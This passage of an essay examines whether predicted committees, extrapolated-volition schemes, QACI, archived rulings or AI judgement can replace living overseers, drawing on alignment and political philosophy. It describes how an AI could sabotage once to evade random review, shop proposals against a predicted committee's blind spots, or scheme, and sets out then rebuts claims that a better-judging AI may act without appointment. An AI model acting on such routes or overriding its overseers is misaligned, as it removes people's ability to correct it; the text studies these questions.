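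He then argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, and that a sufficiently capable AI can predict physical systems. Before an important decision, the AI can work out *Committee(time, proposal)*, the committee's output at a given time for a given proposal, and treat the result as feedback. In his view, the committee doesn't need to meet if the prediction is accurate. He added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one "safely ensconced in the logical structure of the AI's decision-making".

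Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were accurate. They argued that checking them would require some form of human input, though not necessarily people rating one answer at a time. They conceded that human input could be more limited if the check went well, but they still expected to need some because values change and the system might drift. They were also reluctant to assume that the AI knows best and to ignore people who disagree, though they allowed that this might be appropriate in some deployments for safety reasons. They added that even a perfect predictor of human preferences might deceive people, for instance by behaving differently after training. They said their argument applied mainly to training, evaluating and monitoring AI systems, and less to real-time decisions.

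These last positions conflict less than they appear to, because Charlie says what would follow if the prediction were accurate, while Bridgers and colleagues say that people have to find out whether it is. Christiano's random consultations would give both sides much of what they want. Almost no committee would have to meet, and the few that did would keep checking the predictor and eventually reveal drift. The consultations would be a much weaker defence against deliberate sabotage. An agent that misbehaved only once, when it could do the most damage, would have a 99.999% chance of avoiding review, and any review might come after the damage.

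Charlie is partly right about manipulation, because nobody can bribe, threaten or exhaust a committee that never meets. But if an AI can consult a predicted committee with almost no effort, it can also try thousands of versions of a proposal and submit the one that exploits the members' blind spots. It would accurately predict their approval, but they would have approved for bad reasons. The predictor is also a program on a physical computer. Alex Turner made a related objection under Dai's post, that the process that scores a predictor is part of the physical world, so the predictor's output might influence it.

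Charlie's earlier argument also applies to his committee. If people's conclusions depend on what they have read and how someone frames the question, the committee may have no single answer to predict. The five members might approve a release if they hear from the engineers first and refuse it if they hear from the security team first. Whoever sets up the prediction has to choose the order, and could choose the one that gives the result they prefer. Someone has to choose the order for a real meeting too, but a member of a real committee can notice that she has heard only one side and ask to hear the other. A very good prediction would include her request if the predicted meeting allows her to make it.

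Bridgers and colleagues also want to keep people involved because people may catch errors that AI misses. This claim about skill has become harder to defend. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, people and an AI checked 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. When people judged only the cases in which the AI had low confidence, the combined accuracy of the people and the AI was 89.3%. It was 91.3% when those people could also see the evidence the AI had found.

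Later work on a wider range of tasks found much smaller gains from combining human and AI answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that groups of three people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items, so combining the two could have helped a lot. But the methods they tested for deciding whose answer to use did slightly worse, on average, than using the better of the two sources alone.

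All three studies scored answers against a known correct one, so they measured who judges better, not how well an AI predicts a committee. Their results are irrelevant to the argument, repeated by Xu and colleagues, that people are the source of information about their own values. But the argument from skill does depend on such results. Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone consistently outperforms humans and AI together, "there is little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops."

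## The view that the better judgement should decide

A model that perfectly reproduces the five board members' decisions also reproduces their mistakes. People who think the better judgement should decide therefore want a better standard than what the members would say today. Some would follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Others would let an AI decide by its own assessment once it judges better than people do.

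### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

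Most cases are harder than the example of the boxes, so Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes beyond the real person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. If a board member would refuse after reading one more page of the test results, her refusal is a short-distance volition, but if she would refuse only after ten years of moral philosophy, it is at least a medium-distance one.

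*Coherent extrapolated volition*, usually shortened to CEV, applies this to all of humanity. In outline, a very powerful AI would:

1. Build models of people's minds, perhaps from complete readouts of their brains.
2. Work out what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together.
3. Look for wishes on which the extrapolated people agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.
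4. Act on the shared wishes, and ask the extrapolated people whether some other procedure should replace this one.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He wants the AI to call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, if people's wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory.

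He was unsure about much of this. By the time he published the essay, he doubted that the starting procedure should include the rules about agreement, because those rules might make the procedure too hard to replace. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as something to attempt only if one is extremely confident that one can align an advanced AI with complicated goals.

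CEV would be an unusual stand-in because it models people who have never existed. Its output could be something no living person believes, so we can't check it by asking people, as we could check a prediction of the board's vote by asking the board.

### One person thinking for centuries

Before he designed the counterfactual loop, Christiano tried to define an extrapolated goal exactly. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding its goal instead of the goal itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, describes the main steps. Someone makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which the modelled person can think for centuries about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever *utility function*, or scoring of possible outcomes, the person settles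 on.

We can write *b* for the brain model, *E* for the environment, *T* for the time allowed and *D* for the process of deliberation:

$$U = D(b, E, T)$$

Nobody has to run this process to completion. The number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$ is definite although nobody can count them, and *U* could be equally definite. The AI would act on its best estimate of *U* and improve the estimate as it learned more. The appeal is that people in a hurry could leave the philosophy to someone with plenty of time.

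Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. A commenter in the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that it met even the "not terrible" bar. The AI pursues a high score, and the imagined person decides what scores highly, so the commenter worried that the AI might get the person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. This could happen without any message passing between them, because if the person thinks carefully about the AI that will act on her answer, her expectations about its behaviour could affect what she writes.

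### One day in a person's past

The *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, attaches the imagined deliberation to a real event. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, worked out a mathematical version at the research group Orthogonal. *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of posts about the project, lists it as a possible implementation of CEV. A simple version goes like this:

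1. A program generates a very large file of random data and shows it to a person at a computer. This file is the "question".
2. The person spends a day with it and sends back a file, the "answer". Until then the program does nothing else.
3. The program then starts a powerful AI. Its goal depends on what the person would have answered that day if the file had contained a different question, such as what goal an AI should have.
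4. The imagined answer can request another imagined day, with notes from the previous one. This continues until an answer states a goal in formal mathematics.

The random file works like a serial number for one stretch of history, letting the AI identify the right person on the right day. It contains almost no information about the person's values, but the AI can then learn about that person in any way available to it. Because the day is over before the AI starts, the AI can't bribe, threaten or persuade the person who lived through it.

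QACI and Christiano's proposal both combine an archive with a model. A record of a person's brain, or of one day, determines whose judgement counts, and a model supplies everything that person goes on to conclude. Neither is an archived stand-in in the ordinary sense, because neither applies a ruling the person actually made. If the company recorded Ana for a day and the AI worked out what she would decide about releases after a million more such days, she would never have made that decision, even though the recording was genuine.

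Long chains of imagined days also give small accidents many chances to matter. The person might spill coffee on the keyboard and send nonsense to the next day. If each day has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the chain, a chain of a million days has only about a 37% chance of escaping:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10^6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.37$$

Running a thousand slightly different versions of each day and comparing their answers would remove most of the influence of chance events such as spilled coffee, but it would do much less to correct for a persuasive bad idea that most of the versions came to accept.

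### Letting the AI use its own judgement

Under delegation to AI judgement, an AI reaches its own conclusions instead of trying to work out someone else's, as it would under CEV or QACI. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a case for delegation that depends heavily on competition. It argues that as AI systems improve, people who refuse to defer to them on more and more decisions will fall behind those who do, and that the systems will eventually be too capable for people to restrain.

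Full deference, in the essay's sense, means trusting AIs with nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions, without being able to contain them if they turn out to be hostile. That work includes deciding whether to build more capable AIs and defer to them too, which is very close to the release board's own job.

Under the essay's conditions, the AIs must not be *scheming*, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must do good, faithful work on confusing, open-ended tasks whose results people can't effectively check. They also need to be wise, which includes forming sound beliefs with little or no feedback. They should remain corrigible to some group of humans or to a structure that humans ultimately run, such as part of the US government. Humans would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how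 Earth should be governed.

The first AIs don't have to be perfect. The hope is that if they start out good enough, they will make their successors more aligned and wiser, and those successors will do the same for theirs. The essay calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Its author guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers.

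That figure is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes the good start. The essay mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, though it says avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. The author also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how the basin works or whether it is real. The author would much prefer to have more time, and thinks deferring in a rush would be hugely risky.

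Deference can also be partial. If AIs are trustworthy at everything except strategy, humans can keep making the strategic choices until later systems are good enough. The essay recommends deferring to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because more capable ones are harder to align and more likely to scheme. Even AIs no smarter than top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people.

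This argument supports handing decisions over, and people can only hand over decisions that are theirs to make. It gives the company's owners a reason to appoint an AI to the board's job, but it doesn't give an AI a reason to take the job without being appointed. The requirement of corrigibility fits this reading, because some human body would keep the power to correct the AIs. In practice, though, that body may not be able to tell when to use this power, since it can't check the AIs' work.

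### From better judge to boss

Some people would go further and say that the AI doesn't need to be appointed. They would argue that if it judges releases better than the board, its decisions will have better results and should therefore bind the company. Estlund's "expert/boss" objection, that being right doesn't make anyone boss, applies to the inference from better results to binding authority. If your neighbour understands investments better than you do, you have a good reason to ask for her advice, and perhaps to give her control of your savings. But she isn't entitled to move them without your permission, even if you would end up richer.

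The best reply draws on Raz's account, which bases authority on whether obedience helps people act on the reasons they already have. The company's engineers already have reason not to release software that will hurt people. If they would avoid such releases more reliably by obeying the AI than by obeying the board or using their own judgement, then on this account the AI has a serious claim to their obedience. The reply is more convincing for decisions about releasing software than for decisions about a person's own savings. Board members don't serve for their own sake, and patients in a hospital that runs the software, who could die if it fails, probably care more about whether it works than about who approved it.

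Raz accepts that in some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a machine could choose a better one. Krook (2025) extends this concern to society as a whole in *When Autonomy Breaks*. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than we do. People could then either make their own choices and get worse results, or submit. He compares this to putting all of humanity under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs. He also expects people to lose the ability to decide as they stop using it.

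Krook holds that no benefit can compensate for lost autonomy. That is too strong an objection to an AI on a release board, because most customers have no say in releases now and would not lose control of their lives if an AI replaced the directors. But the conservatorship comparison does support Estlund. A guardian's power normally comes from a court, and a relative can't assume it just by being wise. The point about skill also matters to the board, because directors who haven't examined a release for five years will struggle to notice that the AI has started making mistakes.

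Raz's reply also depends on people doing better by obeying the AI, and those who must obey need some way to tell whether they do. On a task such as checking sentences for factual errors, researchers can compare the AI's answers with known correct ones. A release board exists to prevent rare disasters, so there are very few cases to compare, and nobody finds out whether a refused release would have caused a disaster. Redwood's conditions include good work on the sort of task that people can't check. An AI might therefore meet Raz's standard without anyone being able to know that it does.

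There could also be several better judges. Suppose AIs from two rival companies both have better records than the board, and one would approve a release while the other would refuse it. The engineers can't obey both, so somebody has to decide which to follow, perhaps by choosing the one with the better record. But people can reasonably disagree about how to score a record, for instance about how many useful products an AI may block to prevent one serious accident.

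Estlund's test for a claim to expertise is whether a wide range of reasonable people could accept it. An AI could plausibly pass this test on the question of whether a model can break into a bank's servers. It would have much more trouble on the question of whether faster medical research is worth a slightly higher risk of cyberattack, because people disagree about what a good answer would be and therefore about who is an expert.

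Better judgement is a strong reason to give an AI the job, and a board that ignored a proven better judge might well be negligent. But the AI would still lack the board's authority until someone with the power to grant it did so. The results-based argument is strongest for giving the AI a power to stop actions. If an AI with an excellent record expects a disaster tomorrow, waiting a week for the board to investigate would do little harm compared with the possible disaster. Yudkowsky wanted the same asymmetry in CEV, and it gives the owners a good reason to grant the AI a temporary veto before they consider letting it approve anything.

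### Who chooses the method

Defenders of CEV can answer Estlund without claiming that an expert should rule, because the AI would carry out humanity's own wishes. Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of CEV that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god.

Yudkowsky's own advice about friends makes this harder to accept. He says that a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If a friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer, and Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. This is because people are bad at extrapolating, and because evolution has left them too eager to meddle in others' lives for those others' supposed good. A well-designed AI might have neither fault, and Yudkowsky says that different precautions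 apply to it. But the AI could still treat any objection Fred made to its conclusion as the opinion of a less informed Fred.

If the extrapolated people wouldn't want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, a CEV system is supposed to replace itself with something they do want, or shut down. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a *Last Judge*, a living person who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. He hesitates because someone from 1800 who saw America in 2000 might have vetoed it out of shock at interracial marriage. Of the two safeguards, only the Last Judge provides a real overseer, since the first relies on the AI to predict people's objection correctly.

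Different ways of improving a person can also lead to different verdicts. Suppose Ana is inclined to refuse a release because she distrusts the engineers. If she knew everything about the system, she might approve it. If she were as cautious as she wishes to be, she might refuse it whatever the tests showed. If she had spent years debating with the other four members, she might have adopted their view, or they might have adopted hers. Each verdict is recognisably what Ana would want under better conditions, and her present wishes may not determine which conditions are the right ones.

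*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises this point against Christiano's proposal. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out of the brain model. But the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people care about others' suffering. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include it, and that decision could affect what the modelled person concludes after several centuries. Choosing *b*, *E* and *T* in the formula requires the same kind of decision. The essay objects that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which people have far weaker intuitions. It accepts that any sufficiently long deliberation might reach the same answer, but doesn't think this is certain enough to risk the future on.

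Yudkowsky's solution is to let the extrapolated people choose the method of extrapolation, but the AI needs a method before it can ask them. He accepts this and says different starting methods might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he writes that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the programmers still choose the starting method.

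Constitutions have drafters too, and people don't usually conclude that the drafters rule forever. A constitution can gain authority when the people it will govern ratify it. They could ratify a method of extrapolation in the same way, perhaps after seeing what it recommends in cases they understand. Its authority would then come from the agreement of living people, with all their present ignorance, rather than from the wisdom of their imagined successors.

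### What developers tell their models

AI companies have to take a position on this when they describe how their models should behave. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models allows short-distance extrapolation. Claude should look for the purpose behind a request and read it neither too literally nor too liberally, much as a sensible helper would hand Fred box B. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can raise concerns but should respect the user's choice.

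The constitution is much stricter about oversight. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals (Anthropic and the businesses and users Claude works for) have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. A predicted refusal therefore counts, but a prediction that they would agree if they knew what Claude knows doesn't license it to resist correction. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be confident that going against its overseers would be good, and that humans might agree if they had the same evidence. But they don't have it, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI they can trust anyway.

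The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec reaches a similar position on different grounds. It tells models to consider the intent behind instructions as well as their wording, but to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to them and from the Spec itself. It specifically rules out acting as an enforcer of morality. A model that overrode a user to serve what humanity would want after centuries of reflection would be pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

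Neither document rules out giving AI more authority later. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, which leaves people to decide when.

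## The view that only living people can hold the authority

A stricter view than Anthropic's is that living people must always keep the final say over oversight decisions, however accurate or wise a stand-in becomes. Four arguments support this view, some much older than AI, and a person can accept any one without the others. They apply to different stand-ins, so someone who rejects a model of the board may have no objection to an archive of its rulings.

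### What the board would have said

Suppose a model predicts that all five board members would approve a release, and the company ships the product without asking them. When Ana, one of the board members, complains, the company replies that she would have said yes.

Ronald Dworkin explained what is wrong with this kind of reply in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls's theory of justice asks what principles people would agree on if they temporarily knew nothing about their own talents, tastes and ambitions. Dworkin granted for the sake of argument that they would choose Rawls's principles. But he denied that this was a reason to enforce those principles on people who had never agreed to them, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

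One of his examples is a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he knows he is about to win. The second player would certainly have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the possibility before the game. But nobody did, and saying that he would have agreed is only an indirect way of arguing that abandoning the hand is fair. If he can answer that argument, the hypothetical agreement gives him no further reason to abandon the hand, whereas a real agreement would count against him even if he had misjudged his own interests when he made it.

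Dworkin also imagines a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know it was valuable. He learns its value on Tuesday, and no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, suppose the release board would have approved a system in March, but in April testers find that the system can break into bank servers. The company can't justify releasing it in May on the grounds that the board would have approved it in March.

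A good model of the board would avoid that mistake, because it would predict the May vote from what the members know in May. Dworkin makes an exception for a similar case. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would consent to a transfusion. Dworkin says that if the man would, he has lost nothing by not being consulted. Taken literally, this reasoning would also cover a conscious patient who would have said yes, but most conscious patients would object strongly to a surgeon who didn't ask.

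*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (David Enoch, 2017) offers a way to explain the difference by separating two concerns people have when they talk about autonomy. The first is *non-alienation*, which means living by one's own deepest commitments, and the second is *sovereignty*, which means having the last say over something. In Enoch's example of sovereignty, a daughter who worries about her father's health won't pass him the salt. Her refusal doesn't alienate him from his deepest commitments, since salt has nothing to do with them, but once he insists, the decision is his because it is his dinner.

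Enoch tests hypothetical consent by asking why actual consent matters in a particular case, and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. Sometimes it could. He compares two unconscious patients who need blood and would both refuse it if awake. One is afraid of needles and regards his fear as something to overcome. The other is a Christian Scientist whose religious objection to transfusions is central to who she is. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the first patient, but that treating the second is at least more troubling, because it would be an assault on her self. Neither patient has made a decision, so the difference must come from what they would want and how deeply they are committed to it.

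A critic could object that the patient's reasons alone justify the treatment and that her hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch answers that many different reasons can lead to the same consent. It may be enough that the patient would accept blood, and the doctor doesn't need to know whether she would accept it because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper.

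But hypothetical consent can't satisfy the concern for sovereignty, because a power to permit something has its effect only when its holder uses it. If the father has the last say about salt, what he would have said under other conditions doesn't matter. Enoch thinks sovereignty is crucial in politics too. If a dictatorship's policies fit everyone's deepest commitments but the people have no say, it is "still very much a dictatorship". He concludes that accounts of legitimate political authority based on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

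The release board's authority is almost entirely a matter of sovereignty. Its members have the last say on releases, and predicting their decision is different from their making it. They aren't deciding how to live their own lives, and few of them would feel alienated from their deepest commitments if the company released a product they would have held back. Non-alienation matters more for the customers. If a release fits the customers' values, that is a good reason to approve it, but someone with the authority to approve it still has to do so.

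Enoch cites an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that shows why better predictions wouldn't help. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Board members could easily feel the same way about releases. They might be willing to approve nearly all of them and still be furious if a model approved one for them. A perfect model of the members would predict both their approval and their fury.

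So a model of the board isn't entitled to decide for members who are available and haven't authorized it, even if it predicts their decisions perfectly. The same is true of an official who infers their approval. The argument is weaker when nobody can ask the overseer. Enoch thinks sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious. That leaves more room for substituted judgment, the medical standard of deciding as the patient would have.

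Dworkin's criticism doesn't apply to an AI that decides by its own judgement, because such an AI doesn't claim that anyone would have consented. But the concern for sovereignty still applies, since someone with the last say must have given the AI the decision. An archive of the board's rulings is open to Dworkin's criticism only when someone claims that the board would have extended a ruling to a new case, because only then does the ruling become hypothetical.

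### Rule by the dead

Even a decision that someone actually made may lose its authority over time. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it during their lives but can't control it afterwards. He wrote that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it.

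Jefferson used French mortality tables to work out how long a law should last. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and live to the ages in the table. At any moment it has 348,417 people over the age of 21, and half of them will be dead in 18 years and eight months. After about 19 years, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are dead, and Jefferson concluded that the law expires with them. Enforcing it longer, he wrote, is "an act of force and not of right". He proposed the same limit for constitutions and public debts.

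His method gives a much shorter limit for the release board. If the longest-serving of the five members leaves each year, three of the five who made a ruling will be gone after three years, so the ruling should lapse then. Even this may be too long, because the limit depends only on how quickly the members change. The technology could change enough within months to make a ruling about which AI systems are safe out of date.

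Jefferson rejected the objection that the living can repeal any law they dislike. He wrote that the power of repeal "is not an equivalent" to automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all prevent a majority from using it. If laws expire automatically, supporters have to gather the votes to keep a law, rather than opponents having to gather the votes to end it.

In *The Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine called governing beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He was attacking Edmund Burke, who had cited an English Parliament of a century earlier that submitted itself and its descendants to the monarchy for ever. But Paine accepted that old laws can keep their force as long as living people can repeal them and choose not to, since this "passes for consent". On his view, the release board's old rulings could still bind the company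 if the current members can overturn them. That is much more convincing if the members know what the rulings are, since they can hardly have chosen to keep a ruling that was made before they joined and that none of them has read.

*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) is the most direct reply to Jefferson. Madison warned that a government with an expiry date might leave a gap before its successor took over, and that most property rights would lapse with the laws behind them unless legislators renewed those laws in time. He also objected in principle that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. For example, a debt taken on to repel an invasion benefits people who weren't yet born.

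Madison's most fundamental point was that majority rule itself depends on tacit assent. A majority can bind a minority only because everyone has accepted majority rule, yet nobody asks each new adult to accept it explicitly. If silence could never count as assent, people born into a society wouldn't be bound by its votes. Jefferson's own argument relies on majority decisions, so it depends on tacit assent too.

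Modern defenders of constitutions have developed a different reply. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent could rest on a document that pre-empts later consent. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarises Holmes's answer as the claim that people can't decide anything together while their decision procedure is always open to dispute. By making the procedure hard to change, a constitution's framers enable later generations to act.

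Critics compare a constitution to *precommitment*, in which someone deliberately prevents their future self from making a particular choice. The standard example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without swimming to his death. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that Ulysses binds himself because he knows he will be temporarily irrational, whereas later citizens who disagree with the people who wrote their constitution may be perfectly rational. He adds that judges have to interpret abstract principles, while Ulysses's crew has a precise order to follow.

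Kis accepts both differences but denies that they settle the matter. He argues that people who are rational throughout can still have good reason to commit themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. He also thinks that people can keep adequate control over those who act for them without giving precise orders. But his examples are legislatures and courts, in which living people exercise judgement. His argument would support a lasting rule that no product may ship before the board has voted, but it offers much less support for letting a program apply a ten-year-old verdict on one product to another.

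The British prime minister's *letters of last resort* are a harder case. On taking office, each prime minister writes sealed instructions to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. A commander is to open the letter only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government and nobody is left with the authority to give orders. The contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and leaving the choice to the commander. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

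A prime minister's letter ordering retaliation is an archived stand-in, and if the prime minister has died in the attack, it is also a literal case of governing beyond the grave. But it avoids several of the usual problems. The prime minister actually made the decision, specifically for this kind of emergency, and the order can be almost as precise as the one Ulysses gave. The letter also has the expiry date Jefferson demanded, because it lapses when the prime minister's term ends.

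The letter does worse by Paine's standard. Survivors in Scotland might want the commander not to fire, but if they can't reach the submarine, their failure to overrule the letter doesn't pass for consent. The prime minister also couldn't know who would attack, or whether retaliation would still protect anyone. If the letter leaves the choice to the commander, a living person decides with whatever information is available, so the difficulty largely disappears.

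The best defence of the letter is that without it, the commander would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons with no guidance from any elected leader. This defence works only while no lawful superior is available. If a surviving minister with the authority to give orders made contact, the commander would have no good reason to prefer the letter. The letter is therefore a poor precedent for a company that has an archive of old rulings but could call five living board members.

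Perfect accuracy wouldn't overcome Jefferson's objection either. If a model of the prime minister could take in reports of the attack and work out exactly what she would have ordered, it might be a much better guide to her wishes than a letter she wrote three years earlier. But she would still be dead, and the model's output, unlike the letter, wouldn't be an order she gave. The objection therefore counts against archives that living people can't readily overturn and against models of people who no longer hold office. It doesn't apply to a model of the present board, an inference about what its members want now, or an AI to which living people have delegated a decision they can take back.

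### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue for human judges on the grounds of *role-reversibility*, the ideal that those who judge others could be judged in the same way themselves. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", and she might one day stand trial before a jury herself. They say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They see role-reversibility as a form of self-rule and as one of the best reasons to keep criminal juries.

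Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later argued in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that this reason would remain even if machines produced better results by every measure. Role-reversibility allows for mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy requires role-reversibility of human judges, but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, a human judge who knew that she could never stand trial might become careless or cruel. If that is why role-reversibility matters, a machine that is reliably careful and fair doesn't need it. This argument is weaker if role-reversibility also matters because citizens should judge one another as equals, since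 the relationship would then matter as well as its effects on the verdict.

The argument needs some adjustment to fit a release board, which judges products rather than defendants. People who depend on the product, such as patients in a hospital that runs the software, are most exposed to a bad decision. A director who goes to the same hospital shares some of their risk, but a director who lives abroad and never uses the product shares hardly any, even though both are living humans. Role-reversibility is therefore also a reason to choose particular living overseers, perhaps by giving seats to people whom the decisions will affect.

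This argument could even favour a machine in some cases. If a board had to decide whether to delete an AI that had interests of its own, another AI could more easily end up in the first AI's position than any director could. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's remark about robot defendants seems to allow for this.

As long as the people at risk are human, role-reversibility counts against both a model of the board and an AI that uses its own judgement, since neither could become a patient. It counts less clearly against archives and inferred approval, because a human official who shares the risk might apply the old ruling or draw the inference. The letters of last resort are an unusual case because the prime minister may be as vulnerable to a nuclear war as anyone else, but she can no longer be harmed by the time a commander opens the letter.

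Even a perfectly accurate model wouldn't satisfy Henderson and Brennan-Marquez. If Ana were a juror, a perfect model of her would spare every defendant she would have spared, but in their view it wouldn't have shown mercy. A defendant who is spared might not care about the distinction, but one who is sent to prison might care a great deal whether another person had looked at his case and decided that he belonged there. Few oversight decisions are like this. Deciding whether a software patch is safe doesn't call for mercy, so role-reversibility is a much weaker reason to insist on a living overseer for patches than for criminal trials.

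### Someone to answer for the decision

When a release goes wrong, people want to know who is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for harm done by learning machines that their makers and operators could neither predict nor control. It seems unfair to blame those people for what they couldn't control, and pointless to blame the machine. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that armies should not use autonomous weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

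Some kinds of responsibility are easier to preserve than others. A company can agree in advance to compensate anyone harmed by its products, whoever or whatever approved them. *Answerability* is harder to preserve because it requires somebody who can give the reasons for a decision, defend them against criticism and change course if they turn out to be bad.

People can't easily justify a decision that a model made in their place. Suppose a model of a board approves a patch that crashes a hospital's servers, and the hospital asks why. The chair could say that the model gave a 97% chance that the board would approve. That is evidence about how the board would vote, but it isn't a reason to think the patch was safe. A board member could try to defend the vote the model cast in her name. She might do it well, but she would be working out her reasons after the crash, for a decision she didn't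 make.

Delegation to AI judgement might do better on this point, because the AI can explain why it thought the patch was safe, possibly in more detail than any director could. The hospital would need some way to tell whether the explanation described what had led to the decision. People's explanations of their own decisions aren't always accurate either, but the hospital can ask whoever appointed a director to remove her.

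Defenders of stand-ins can reply that the people who choose a stand-in should answer for it, as managers answer for the staff they hire. This fills much of the gap in accountability. If the company adopted a poorly tested model or ignored signs that it was failing, its directors bear a great deal of responsibility. The reply is weaker when the directors chose carefully. They may have known that the model would misjudge one patch in 10,000 and decided that this was better than the alternatives. They can defend that decision to the hospital, but they may be unable to explain why the model approved this particular patch.

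A human signature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI for rulings on contested unemployment benefits. The system would read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy.

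The referee's name would be on every ruling, so a claimant would know whom to ask. But the referee could hardly have weighed all the evidence herself in five minutes, and the reasons she signed would mostly be the machine's. The procedure might also discourage her from disagreeing, since only a disagreement leads to an investigation. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) raises the same doubt about European rules that require human involvement, asking whether a person's mere presence makes them accountable or is largely symbolic.

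Answerability therefore rules out any of the four kinds of stand-in only when nobody is prepared to explain and defend its decisions. It also counts against a living overseer who signs whatever appears on her screen. The archive is particularly weak here, because the people who made an old ruling may have died or forgotten their reasons. Written reasons help, but someone still has to answer new objections.

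Perfect accuracy wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model that predicted the directors' votes perfectly would also repeat their mistakes, and somebody would still have to answer for them. If the directors told the hospital that they would have approved the patch too, they would be admitting to poor judgement without explaining the decision. The objection would be much weaker if they had promised beforehand to defend the model's votes as their own and had stayed well enough informed to do so.

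### Whether anyone has a right to a human decision

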